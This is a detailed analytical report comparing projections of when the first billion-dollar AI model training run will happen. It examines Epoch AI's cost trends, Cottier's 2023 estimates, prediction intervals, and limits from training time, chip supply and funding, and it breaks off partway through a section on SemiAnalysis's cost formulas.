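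GPT-3.5 is the exception, and it shows how much the projected date depends on when the calculation is made. An analyst who made the same calculation in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out, would have started from GPT-3.5 and arrived at December 2028, two years later than the date based on GPT-4.

The record for training cost also rises in jumps. After OpenAI Five, almost three years passed before a more expensive model, GPT-3.5, appeared, and it cost only a quarter more. GPT-4 followed four months later and cost eight times as much as GPT-3.5. A smooth curve therefore can't predict the month of the first billion-dollar model, even if its growth rate and starting cost are exactly right.

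Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found an even larger change in the distance between record holders and the trend, which it fitted to 124 systems of all sizes. AlphaGo Zero cost about 5,000 times the trend value (3.7 OOM). PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost 50 times the trend value (1.7 OOM). Small research models pull that trend down, so these multiples are much larger than those in the table. If record holders keep moving closer to the trend, a projection that starts from one of them will give too early a date.

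### Why the interval on the growth rate is not a forecast interval

The interval of 2.0 to 2.9 is a confidence interval for the slope of the trend, so it does not imply 90% confidence that the first billion-dollar run will come between March 2026 and November 2027. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), a guide for forecasters, distinguishes a confidence interval, which is for a fixed but unknown quantity such as the slope of the true trend, from a prediction interval, which is for a future observation such as the cost of one model in 2027. The prediction interval has to be wider, because a new model's cost would miss the trend line even if the slope were known perfectly.

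The textbook formula shows where the extra width comes from. In the version that the free textbook publisher OpenStax teaches for regressions, the half-width of the prediction interval is, in standard notation:

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical distance of the points from the line, n is the number of points, x is the date of the forecast and x̄ is the average date in the data. The factor t depends on the confidence level and is about 1.68 for a 90% interval with 51 points. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of a single new model. The other two terms account for uncertainty about the line, and the last one grows as the forecast date moves away from x̄.

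In the author's regression, s is 0.81 OOM, so a typical model's cost is about six times above or below the line. For the start of 2027, the three terms under the root are 1, 0.02 and 0.21. The scatter of individual models therefore contributes more than four times as much to the variance as the uncertainty about the line. The 90% interval for the average frontier model runs from $13 million to $250 million. For a single frontier model, it runs from $1.8 million to $1.8 billion.

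This wide interval can be used to date the first billion-dollar run without choosing a starting model. On this fit, a frontier model released at the start of 2027 has roughly a 9% chance of costing a billion dollars or more. Epoch AI's table adds about seven models a year, and the probability that at least one has cost that much passes one half during 2027. The calculation is rough because it assumes that costs follow a bell curve around the line on a logarithmic scale and that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others. Still, the result is within about a year of the study's date and relies on all 51 models instead of one.

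Even a proper prediction interval tends to be too narrow. Chatfield reports that more than 5% of future values fall outside 95% intervals. This can happen because the analyst picked the wrong model or because the process changed after the data ended. In one example he describes, ten economic models predicted the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. An audit found that uncertainty about the future under any one model accounted for only about 20% of the total uncertainty. Most of the rest came from not knowing which model to use.

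The billion-dollar date has the same problem on a smaller scale. Before calculating any interval, an analyst chooses whether to include the TPU models and which model to start from. Leaving out the TPU models moves the date by nine months, and starting from Gemini Ultra moves it by thirteen. Each shift is about as large as the shift from using a growth rate at one end of its interval.

A date can also be uncertain when the growth rate is well known. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have grown longer by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of only 1.3 to 1.5. It projects that runs will reach nine months in 2027, but the 90% interval for that date runs from 2025 to 2029. When a quantity grows slowly, a small error in its estimated level moves the projected date a long way. Training costs grow much faster, so doubling or halving the estimate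 of GPT-4's cost moves the billion-dollar date by months rather than years.

### What has to stay the same

The projection runs three years past the last model in the data. Cottier and colleagues argue that eight years of rapid exponential growth make a stall unlikely in the next few years. Their argument is somewhat persuasive because the trend had already continued through several changes in what the largest models were for, from board games to translation to chatbots. But the next 25-fold increase, to $1 billion, is harder to finance. The earlier growth took the most expensive run from under $1 million to $40 million, which a large technology company can pay without asking its shareholders.

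GPT-4's cluster cost 20 times as much as its training run, and at that ratio the hardware for a billion-dollar run would cost $20 billion. With new chips and a 100-day run, it would cost about $11 billion. That money is needed before the run starts. Cottier and colleagues name investment as a key potential bottleneck, because developers will struggle to raise the capital unless investors believe that the returns will justify the cost. The regression contains no information about those returns, because it is based on what companies chose to spend when AI earned them little.

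Electricity is the other bottleneck they name, and here the study's figures are roughly consistent. Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts, the most of any model in the data. If that grows at the study's rate of 2.2 times a year, the largest run will need about 360 megawatts in November 2026. The hypothetical cluster from the first section needed 380,000 chips for a billion-dollar run, which would draw 380 megawatts at a kilowatt each. The cost trend therefore implies slightly more power than the power trend does, but the gap is small for estimates this rough. Both trends could fail if developers cannot connect to the grid in time.

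Part of the growth in cost has come from longer runs, which cannot keep lengthening indefinitely. Cottier and colleagues cite growth in training time of 1.2 times a year. Dividing the annual cost growth of 2.4 times by 1.2 leaves 2.0 times a year for hardware, but their direct estimate for acquisition cost was 2.5. They attribute the mismatch to the two calculations covering different models, and take it as a sign that their results are sensitive to the sample.

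Epoch AI argues on economic grounds that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. It estimates that runs will reach that limit after the projected date of the first billion-dollar run, so the limit should affect the first ten-billion-dollar run more. If developers stopped lengthening their runs at the start of 2025, the early end of Epoch AI's range, and costs grew by a factor of only 2.0 a year after that, the date when costs cross $1 billion would move to May 2027. Developers could also make up for shorter runs by using more chips at once, in which case the cost of a run might stay on trend while spending on hardware grew faster.

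## Epoch AI's January 2023 report

Epoch AI first looked for a trend in training costs in a January 2023 report by Ben Cottier, who later led the 2024 study. The report covered 124 machine learning systems released between 2009 and 2022. Cottier estimated that the most expensive cost $3.27 million to train and that costs grew by 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1 times, compared with 2.4 times in the 2024 study. Among the largest systems alone, costs grew by 0.2 OOM a year, or 1.6 times. Cottier asked when a single run would cost $233 billion and gave no date for a billion-dollar run, so all the billion-dollar dates below are this report's own calculations from his inputs.

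### From training compute to dollars

For most of the 124 systems, Cottier could not find out how many chips the developer had used or for how long. Estimates of training compute were easier to find, so he divided compute by the amount that a dollar of hardware delivers:

hardware cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilization × hardware lifetime)

Cottier based price-performance on the chip's peak speed. He assumed that every run achieved 35% utilization and that developers replace a chip after two years of constant use. He therefore charged each run for the fraction of those two years that it occupied the chips.

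For example, training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP on Nvidia V100 chips, which perform at most 112 trillion operations a second. Each chip cost about $9,000, or 52 cents an hour over two years. At 35% utilization, the run needs 2.2 million chip-hours and costs $1.1 million (author's arithmetic), which matches Cottier's figure.

This is a kind of amortized cost, but it leaves out electricity, servers and the network. It also writes chips off faster than the 2024 formula, at half the purchase price a year instead of 32% of the current value. The two differences partly cancel. For a new chip, the 2024 formula gives a cost about 30% higher, before electricity, but for a chip more than ten months old it gives a lower one (author's arithmetic).

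Cottier estimated training costs in two ways. The first covered all 124 systems and took price-performance from a trend line through 470 GPUs, along which price-performance doubles every two and a half years (0.12 orders of magnitude a year). The second used the price and speed of the chip that trained each system, which he could do for only 48 systems, all trained on Nvidia GPUs. The second method gave costs about twice as high on average, because Nvidia charges a large premium for data-center chips. For GPT-3, the first method gives $700,000 and the second gives $1.1 million.

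Other analysts had published higher estimates based on rental prices, including $4.6 million for GPT-3 and $9 million to $23 million for PaLM, which Cottier put at $3.2 million. The GPT-3 estimate assumed $1.50 per chip-hour and 25% utilization. Cottier used different values for both, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two GPT-3 estimates.

### Two growth rates

| Systems | Source of price-performance | Number | Growth in OOM a year (90% interval) | Predicted average cost at the start of 2030 |
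|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Trend line | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | $500 million |
| All | Actual chips | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | $200 million |
| All | Both combined | | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | $350 million |
| Large-scale | Trend line | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | $80 million |

The rate of cost growth for all systems is close to the rate expected from trends in compute and chip prices alone. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute had doubled every 5.6 months since 2010, or grown by 0.65 OOM a year. Subtracting 0.12 OOM a year for cheaper computing leaves expected cost growth of 0.53 OOM a year.

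The "large-scale" category also comes from that paper. Sevilla and colleagues argued that a separate trend began in late 2015, when large companies started training systems with 10 to 100 times more compute than usual. They chose the systems in this group by intuition, then found a statistical cut-off that justified the choice. Compute in the group grew more slowly, doubling every nine to ten months, but they warned that the slowdown could be noise. Cottier added five newer systems to the group after looking at a plot of his own data.

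The two trends cannot both continue. If they did, the average system in 2030 would cost $500 million and the average large-scale system only $80 million, even though large-scale systems are the ones that use an unusually large amount of compute. The fitted lines cross around the end of 2026 (author's arithmetic). Cottier noticed the conflict but still concluded that spending on the largest systems had grown more slowly than spending on the rest.

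### How AlphaGo Zero flattened the large-scale trend

The large-scale data run from October 2015 to June 2022. AlphaGo Zero came out near the beginning, in October 2017, at an estimated cost of $1.5 million. No system cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG, at $2.1 million, four years later. A point that high near the left end of a regression raises that end of the line and lowers the slope.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting model. Training costs grew by 0.07 orders of magnitude a year from AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics and the most expensive system in the data, but by 0.32 a year from GPT-3 to Minerva (author's arithmetic).

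Cottier gave much the same explanation. He did not publish a trend for large-scale systems without the AlphaGo programs, but he ran a related test on all systems. Growth was 0.44 orders of magnitude a year when the data started in September 2015, and 0.58 when it started on 20 October 2017, just after AlphaGo Zero.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) found that compute at the frontier had grown by 4.2 times a year since 2018 without AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master, and by 3.3 times with them. Once the improvement in price-performance is subtracted, these rates imply that cost grew by about 0.50 and 0.40 OOM a year, respectively. Extrapolating from Minerva at these rates would put the first billion-dollar run in June 2027 without the two programs and in September 2028 with them (author's arithmetic).

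Even the lower of these rates is twice Cottier's 0.2, so the AlphaGo programs cannot explain the whole difference. The 2024 figures include GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which steepen the trend. The selection method also matters, since Cottier and colleagues too found a flatter cost trend when they selected models by their distance above the compute trend.

AlphaGo Zero may not have been an outlier. Cottier's cost estimate of $1.5 million implies training compute of about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but a later version of Epoch AI's database lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 500 times less. The two figures may differ because only one includes the simulated games that generated the training data, which used most of the program's computing. By Cottier's method, the lower figure would make the cost about $3,000 (author's arithmetic). AlphaGo Zero would then no longer be among the record holders in the previous section,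 where its cost of $600,000 is also hard to reconcile with the lower compute figure.

### The forecast for $233 billion

Cottier chose $233 billion because it was 1% of US GDP in 2021. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of transformative AI he drew on, had used the same share of GDP as a rough ceiling on what anyone would spend on one training run. He gave several answers, depending on the starting point and growth rate:

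| Starting point | Growth in OOM a year | $233 billion (Cottier) | $1 billion (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, $3.27 million, June 2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | July 2027 |
| $200 million, start of 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | April 2027 |
| $380 million, start of 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | February 2027 |
| Minerva, $3.27 million, June 2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | December 2034 |

The first row is what Cottier called naive extrapolation. The second is his own view before deferring to other forecasters. The third is his best guess, which gives their opinions more weight and has a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062.

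Cottier based the lower growth rates largely on judgment. He first combined his two trends, which gave growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, a run would cost $200 billion by 2035, which he thought was less than 50% likely. Cotra had also predicted that once runs cost about a billion dollars, after 2025, spending would slow to a doubling every two years. Cottier therefore cut the rate by a quarter for his own view and by half for his best guess, and wrote that he chose the size of the cuts by intuition.

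Cottier raised the starting cost for a different reason. Extending the trend from Minerva gives only $60 million for the start of 2025, but he believed that his trend-line method underestimated costs by half. Other analysts' estimates were higher still, and he doubled the costs again for his best guess. The result was $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, so a billion-dollar run could already have happened by 2025.

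Cottier revised the report within nine days of publication. He removed the extrapolated lines from his plots of past costs because they made the extrapolations look like reliable predictions. He also rewrote the summary to give the year of the $233 billion run under different assumptions. The earlier summary gave only his best guess for the growth rate.

### Why three routes lead to 2027

Three of the four rows in the table put the first billion-dollar run between February and July 2027, close to the date in the 2024 study. This looks like strong support for 2027, but the inputs disagree widely. The starting costs for 2025 differ by a factor of six, and the growth rates by more than a factor of two. The dates match because Cottier paired each higher starting cost with a lower growth rate. The table below, which is the author's arithmetic, shows every combination:

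| Cost at the start of 2025 | 0.49 OOM a year | 0.3 OOM a year | 0.2 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | **June 2027** | January 2029 | February 2031 |
| $200 million | June 2026 | **April 2027** | June 2028 |
| $380 million | November 2025 | May 2026 | **February 2027** |

Cottier's own pairs are in bold. If he was right to raise the starting cost but wrong to expect slower growth, the date could be as early as November 2025. In the opposite case it could be as late as 2031.

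The three bold projections give similar dates for a billion-dollar run because they cross near that cost, at about $1.35 billion in October 2027. They diverge at higher costs, ranging from July 2029 to February 2032 for a ten-billion-dollar run and differing by eight years for a $233 billion run. The three projections are also not independent, since Cottier built both adjusted versions from the same data as the naive one.

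Another problem with using the adjusted growth rates for 2027 is that Cottier chose them as constant rates for the whole period until transformative AI, which he thought could last decades. He expected growth to be faster than 0.3 OOM a year for a stretch of two to five years before then, once AI had a visible effect on the economy. If that stretch began in 2025, both adjusted dates are too late.

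The naive extrapolation gives a date close to that of the 2.4-times projection, which reaches a billion dollars in November 2026, because two differences again offset each other. The naive extrapolation starts from Minerva, which cost much less than GPT-4, but it assumes faster growth, at 0.49 OOM a year instead of 0.38. If the growth rates were exchanged, the dates would be three years apart, with a billion dollars reached in January 2029 from Minerva and January 2026 from GPT-4.

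Only the large-scale trend leads to a very different date, and that date is sensitive even to rounding. Cottier rounded the slope from 0.25 to 0.2 because the sample was small. Using 0.25 moves the date from December 2034 to June 2032.

### GPT-4 as a test

OpenAI released GPT-4 six weeks after Cottier's report. The model had finished training in August 2022, the same month Cottier collected his data, so his data did not include the most expensive model of the time.

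The large-scale trend predicted an average cost of $80 million at the start of 2030, with a 90% interval of $6 million to $700 million. Testing this fairly against GPT-4 requires an estimate of its cost by Cottier's method. Stanford HAI's estimate of $78 million, which would put costs at the 2030 level almost seven years early, uses cloud prices, and Cottier's method gives much lower figures.

Cottier calculated that a dollar bought about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP when Minerva came out. His price-performance trend raises that to about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ by March 2023. GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to Epoch AI, so it cost about $21 million at that rate. The 2024 study's amortized figure of $40 million is higher partly because GPT-4 was trained on chips from 2020, which deliver less compute per dollar than the 2023 trend assumes. Cottier's second method gives $46 million with the A100's 2020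 price of $15,000. The $21 million and $46 million figures are this report's own calculations, as are the comparisons below.

GPT-4's $21 million was well below $80 million but far above the large-scale trend, which was at $1.6 million in March 2023 and would not reach $21 million until September 2027. Part of that gap is normal for a record holder, and Minerva had also cost three times the trend value. Extending the trend from Minerva's cost instead gives $21 million in September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's release.

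The faster trend was closer but also too low. It starts from Minerva's cost and grows by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, which puts the most expensive training run in March 2023 at $7 million, a third of GPT-4's cost. If the projection starts from GPT-4 instead, with cost still measured by Cottier's first method, the first billion-dollar run moves from July 2027 to August 2026.

AlphaGo Zero's high cost seemed to be a fluke, but this time the models that followed were expensive too. By the same method, Gemini Ultra cost about $40 million in December 2023. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, cost about $200 million, based on Epoch AI's compute estimate of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3 therefore passed the large-scale trend's 2030 level about five years early, and it cost three times what the faster trend implied for February 2025.

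Cottier's adjusted starting costs for 2025, $200 million to $380 million, were closer to the actual cost than either trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on its final training runs in 2024, which makes that range plausible for the largest run at the start of 2025. Cottier's decision to raise the starting cost has held up better than his decision to lower the growth rate.

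## Projections with faster growth

Several projections put the first billion-dollar run in 2025 or early 2026, about a year before the 2.4-times projection does. Most of them do not price individual models but adjust the growth in training compute for cheaper computing, which the first section did as a rough check:

growth in cost = growth in training compute / growth in price-performance

If the largest run uses four times as much compute as a year earlier, and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute, the run costs about 3.1 times as much (4 / 1.3).

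At different times, Epoch AI has published yearly growth factors of 4 to 5 for compute and 1.3 to 1.49 for price-performance. Depending on which pair an analyst uses, costs grow by a factor of 2.7 to 3.8 a year, and a projection from GPT-4's $40 million reaches a billion dollars between early August 2025 and mid-June 2026. The author of this report calculated every crossing date and projected cost in this section unless the text credits a source.

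### The April 2024 projection

*The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) described a projection by Epoch AI that used this shortcut. Jaime Sevilla, the institute's director, said that compute was still quadrupling every year. Efficiency was improving 1.3-fold a year, so costs were roughly tripling. Epoch AI's median projection reached $140 billion in 2030, the last year on its chart. Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", rather than a forecast that takes everything into account. The range around the median was very wide, partly because little is public about the size and cost of models like GPT-4.

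Meyer says the chart showed hardware cost, without researchers' salaries. That could mean acquisition cost or amortized cost, but the $140 billion figure suggests amortized cost. At growth of 3.1 times a year, reaching $140 billion in 2030 implies a cost when GPT-4 came out of between $22 million (if reached at the end of the year) and $67 million (if reached at the start). GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million is within that range. A projection that started from the $800 million acquisition cost of its cluster would reach $1.7 trillion by the start of 2030.

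The cloud-price cost of $78 million is just outside the range, too close to rule out by arithmetic alone, but a "hardware cost" is unlikely to include a cloud company's profit.

The chart implies that the first billion-dollar training run would come between early August 2025 and early August 2026, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year. A line starting from GPT-4's $40 million instead crosses $1 billion in late January 2026 and reaches $140 billion in June 2030.

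Two months later, Cottier and colleagues published their growth rate of 2.4 times a year. Using this rate instead of tripling delays the projected first billion-dollar run by only ten months, but it lowers the projected cost at the start of 2030 to about $15 billion, roughly a ninth of the chart's figure.

### Epoch AI's later growth rates

Epoch AI has since published three more figures for the growth in training costs, and they do not rise or fall steadily.

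| Published | Growth in cost per year | Data behind it | $1 billion, from GPT-4's $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | About 3.1 | Compute growth of 4, divided by 1.3 | January 2026 |
| 2024, later updated | 2.8 in the title, 2.4 in the text | Costs of individual models since 2016 | April 2026 or November 2026 |
| September 2025 | 2.5 | Costs of frontier models | September 2026 |
| November 2026 | 3.5 | Not stated | October 2025 |

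The figure in the second row comes from *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024). Costs that double every eight months grow 2.8 times a year, but the accompanying text gives 2.4, which is a doubling every nine and a half months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still showed both figures together in September 2025. The title is therefore not evidence of a separate, faster trend.

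The set of models used may explain the mismatch. Epoch AI's table of amortized costs now lists 59 models, most recently xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. The author's earlier regression on the 51 models released by the end of 2023 gave growth of 2.4 times a year. The same regression on all 59 gives 2.7 times a year, or a doubling every 8.2 months. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the title dates from 2024 and the 58 models released by then give a doubling every 8.6 months.

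Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated in September 2025 that training costs were growing 2.5-fold a year and expected them to keep growing two- to threefold a year until 2030. It also has training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and GPU performance per dollar growing 1.3-fold. Dividing the first by the second would put cost growth higher, at 3.1- to 3.8-fold a year.

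A better check uses the purchase price of the largest clusters, which the same analysis found had grown 1.9 times a year. If training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, as Epoch AI found for language models since 2020, amortized cost should grow about 2.7 times a year (1.9 × 1.4).

The highest and most recent figure is from Epoch AI, which wrote in November 2026 that training costs were growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. Epoch AI gave no period, sample or error range. The figure most likely comes from the shortcut in the first section, which gives 3.4 with the institute's current rates for compute and price-performance.

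The price-performance growth rate of 1.49 times a year since 2023 is an average. It tracks how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter. According to Epoch AI, that amount hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. While it was flat, costs would have grown as fast as compute. A projection for 2025 that applies one average rate from GPT-4 onward misses this unevenness, although it should matter less over several years.

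### Why recent language models give a steeper trend

The 2.4 figure covers all kinds of frontier models since 2016, while the compute figure behind the 3.5 covers only the five largest language models at any given time since 2020. Epoch AI's list of costs includes enough models to apply these restrictions one at a time. The growth rates below come from the author's regressions, with the number of models in brackets. Models that also handle images, such as GPT-4, count as language models.

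| Models included | Released by the end of 2023 | Released by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All, since September 2016 | 2.4 (51) | 2.7 (59) |
| Language models, since September 2016 | 3.1 (36) | 3.3 (44) |
| Language models, since January 2020 | 4.1 (25) | 4.0 (33) |
| Language models, since January 2020, without Google's | 4.2 (14) | 4.1 (21) |

The trend is steeper when the sample includes only language models, because this removes the game-playing programs that flatten it. Those programs also flattened the large-scale trend in Cottier's 2023 report. Leaving out just AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master raises the rate for all models up to 2023 from 2.4 to 2.7. Starting the sample in 2020 makes the trend steeper still.

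Google's TPUs affect the growth rate much less here than in the 2024 study, where excluding models trained on them raised it from 2.4 to 3.0. Among language models since 2020, excluding Google's models changes the rate by only 0.1. An error in the TPU price that is about the same for every generation shifts all of Google's costs together, so it has little effect on the growth rate when Google's models are spread evenly over the period.

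Cost estimates for the 33 recent language models give a 90% interval of 3.1 to 5.2 for the growth rate, which includes Epoch AI's 3.5 and excludes 2.4. The faster rate is therefore not just a product of the shortcut.

The shortcut of dividing growth in compute by growth in price-performance gives poor estimates on the same data. Among the 51 models up to 2023, training compute grew about 4.5 times a year and cost grew 2.4 times, so a dollar bought 1.8 times as much compute each year. That is well above any published figure for growth in price-performance. Part of the gain probably came from lower-precision formats, which let a chip work faster by handling shorter numbers. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold saving in power over ten years to these formats, separately from improvements in the chips. For the language models since 2020, compute grew 4.7 times a year and cost grew 4.0 times, so a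 dollar bought only 1.2 times as much compute each year. Dividing by 1.3 or 1.49 would have overestimated the growth in cost for the 51 models and underestimated it for the language models.

The case for applying the steeper rate to GPT-4 is less clear. At 4.1 times a year, the rate an analyst could have calculated at the end of 2023, a training cost starting at GPT-4's $40 million would reach a billion dollars in late June 2025. But GPT-4's cost was about nine times the value of the fitted line for language models at the time, and that line does not reach a billion dollars until January 2027.

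The steeper line partly reflects ordinary large models catching up in cost with the most expensive one. OpenAI Five held the record at the start of 2020, at $4 million, and GPT-4 cost ten times as much a little over three years later. The record therefore grew by a factor of only 2.0 a year, while the cost of a typical large language model quadrupled every year. The October 2025 date assumes that the record grows as fast as the typical cost, which the data up to 2023 do not support. The date could still be roughly right if GPT-4 cost more than $40 million, as the checks on BLOOM and OPT-175B suggest.

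### Extrapolations by generation and to the size of the economy

One well-known projection, made by the blogger Scott Alexander in 2024, extrapolates by model generation instead of by year, with each new GPT costing about 30 times as much as the one before. GPT-4 cost $40 million, so the next generation would cost $1.2 billion. The date depends on how long a generation lasts. GPT-4 followed GPT-3 after 2.8 years, and at that pace the cost would pass a billion dollars in November 2025, almost the same date as if costs grew 3.5 times a year.

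A factor of 30 per generation is a loose average. In Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-3 cost 500 times as much as GPT-2 and came out 15 months later, while GPT-4 cost 20 times as much as GPT-3. The method also depends on how a company names its models, and those names need not reflect cost.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected faster growth than any of the analysts. Meyer reports that in August 2023 he suggested models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. Amodei was in a position to know his own company's plans, which a regression on past models cannot account for, but he did not say which costs he meant.

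In 2023, Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that if the trend continued, the hardware cost of training one model could in theory exceed US gross domestic product around the mid-2030s. Cottier's figure of $233 billion for 1% of US GDP implies a total of $23.3 trillion. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost would reach that total at the start of 2035 if it grew 3.1 times a year, and in 2038 if it grew 2.4 times a year. Heim's date therefore fits the tripling that Sevilla described. Heim meant the projection as a sign that the trend must end. He told Meyer that to justify spending even 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good."

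The think tank Bruegel drew a similar conclusion from slower growth. In World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity*, it extended the 2024 study's growth rates of 2.4 to 2.6 times a year to get $60 billion for a single model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which it called not very plausible. The 2030 figure is four times what the 2.4-times projection gives, mostly because it starts from a higher cost. At 2.5 times a year, Gemini Ultra's cloud price of $191 million grows to $60 billion in early 2030, while a starting cost of $40 million at the end of 2023 grows to only about $10 billion.

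These extrapolations are of little use for projecting the first billion-dollar run, because a trend that cannot continue to 2035 may still have continued through 2025. Whether it did depends on limits that take effect sooner, of which training time and chip supply are the easiest to measure.

### The limit on training time

A longer run does more computing with the same chips, so developers can scale up without buying more hardware. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Its rates since 2020 imply a smaller share, about a fifth, since run length has grown 1.4 times a year (0.15 OOM) and compute has grown 0.7 OOM a year (author's arithmetic).

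The reason to expect a limit is that a long run has to start early. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed release date and cannot change its chips or its training method during the run. If hardware and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then a run lasting L years achieves, up to a constant factor:

L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the gain from computing for longer, and the second is the loss from starting with older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35, which makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's result, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mostly because algorithms could be improving by a factor of anywhere from 2 to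 6 a year.

Epoch AI's central projection is that runs will reach this limit in May 2027, and the early end of its range is August 2025. It based the projection on the training times of 38 language models, each among the five largest when it came out.

Developers have good reason to stop well before the limit. By the formula above, a run half as long as the optimum achieves 82% as much, and a two-month run achieves half as much (author's arithmetic). A shorter run also brings the product to market sooner and puts less money at risk if the experiment fails. In 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that training times for frontier models had settled at around two months. If so, longer runs have already stopped contributing to growth.

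*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI and Harvard students, concluded with more than 95% confidence that the theory does not accurately describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs. The paper still found the upper limits plausible. The nine-month figure is therefore useful as an upper limit, but a poor guide to when growth will slow.

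If runs stop getting longer and developers do nothing else, cost growth falls from 3.5 to 2.5 times a year. Even if runs had stopped getting longer in August 2025, the early end of Epoch AI's range, the first billion-dollar run would come only about three weeks after its projected date of October 2025. A slowdown starting in May 2027 would delay a $100 billion run more, from June 2029 to March 2030. Developers could offset the slowdown by using more chips, if they can get them.

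### The supply of chips

The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6 times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market in large numbers. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI says the signs of this are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

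Training compute for the largest language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year. Part of that growth comes from longer runs, whose length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. The computing power that the largest run uses at any moment has therefore grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. This is faster than the growth in the total computing power of the world's AI chips, which is a factor of 2.5 a year, so a single run must take up a growing share of those chips.

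The largest runs can take up a growing share of computing capacity for some time. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they used about 2.5% of installed capacity. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* suggests a ceiling of 26%, assuming that the best-supplied company might hold a third of AI data-center power and put 80% of it into one run. If run lengths stay constant, and compute grows 5 times a year while supply grows 2.5 times, the share doubles every year and reaches 26% around the start of 2029 (author's arithmetic). After that, compute could grow no faster than supply. If price-performance kept improving at its current rate of 1.49 times a year, cost growth would then slow to about 1.7 times a year (2.5 / 1.49).

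The same 2024 analysis projected that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Electricity would be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the second. If compute quadruples and costs triple every year, the first billion-dollar run would need about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 180 times less than the 2030 figure.

The leading companies have been increasing their share of the supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in spending on compute at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. A share of 20–30% can grow only three- to fivefold, so these companies can't outgrow the supply indefinitely. They also have to divide their chips between training and serving customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for running models appeared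 to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them, which gives developers a reason to limit training.

Individual sites show the same concentration. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. In June 2025 the record was the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. The hypothetical cluster in the first section needed 380,000 H100s to reach a billion dollars of amortized cost in 100 days. On Epoch AI's trend, the record would have passed that size around September 2025 (author's arithmetic). Newer chips offer more computing per dollar, so a real billion-dollar run would need somewhat more computing power than that cluster. Still, if its owner used it all for training, one site could supply most of the hardware for such a run at about the time that growth of 3.5 times a year implies.

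By late 2026, the largest site had reached 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the largest site's capacity will grow only about 2.2-fold a year from November 2026 (author's arithmetic). Such sites take about two years to build, so a decision in 2027 to spend more would add little capacity at such sites before 2029.

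Funding may limit growth before chip supply does. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending faster than their income.

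## SemiAnalysis and others: projections from chips, hours and company spending

All the projections described so far extend a growth rate from past models. SemiAnalysis instead calculated the cost of training a model of a given size from the computation required and the price of chip time. Other analysts started from AI companies' total spending. Any cost, model size or date given without a source is the author's own calculation.

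### From model size to dollars

SemiAnalysis set out its method seven weeks before GPT-4's release, when Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, asked how large a language model could get before training became impractical. The question concerned dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. With the usual six operations per parameter per token, the calculation is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

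chip-hours = training compute / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × $1.50

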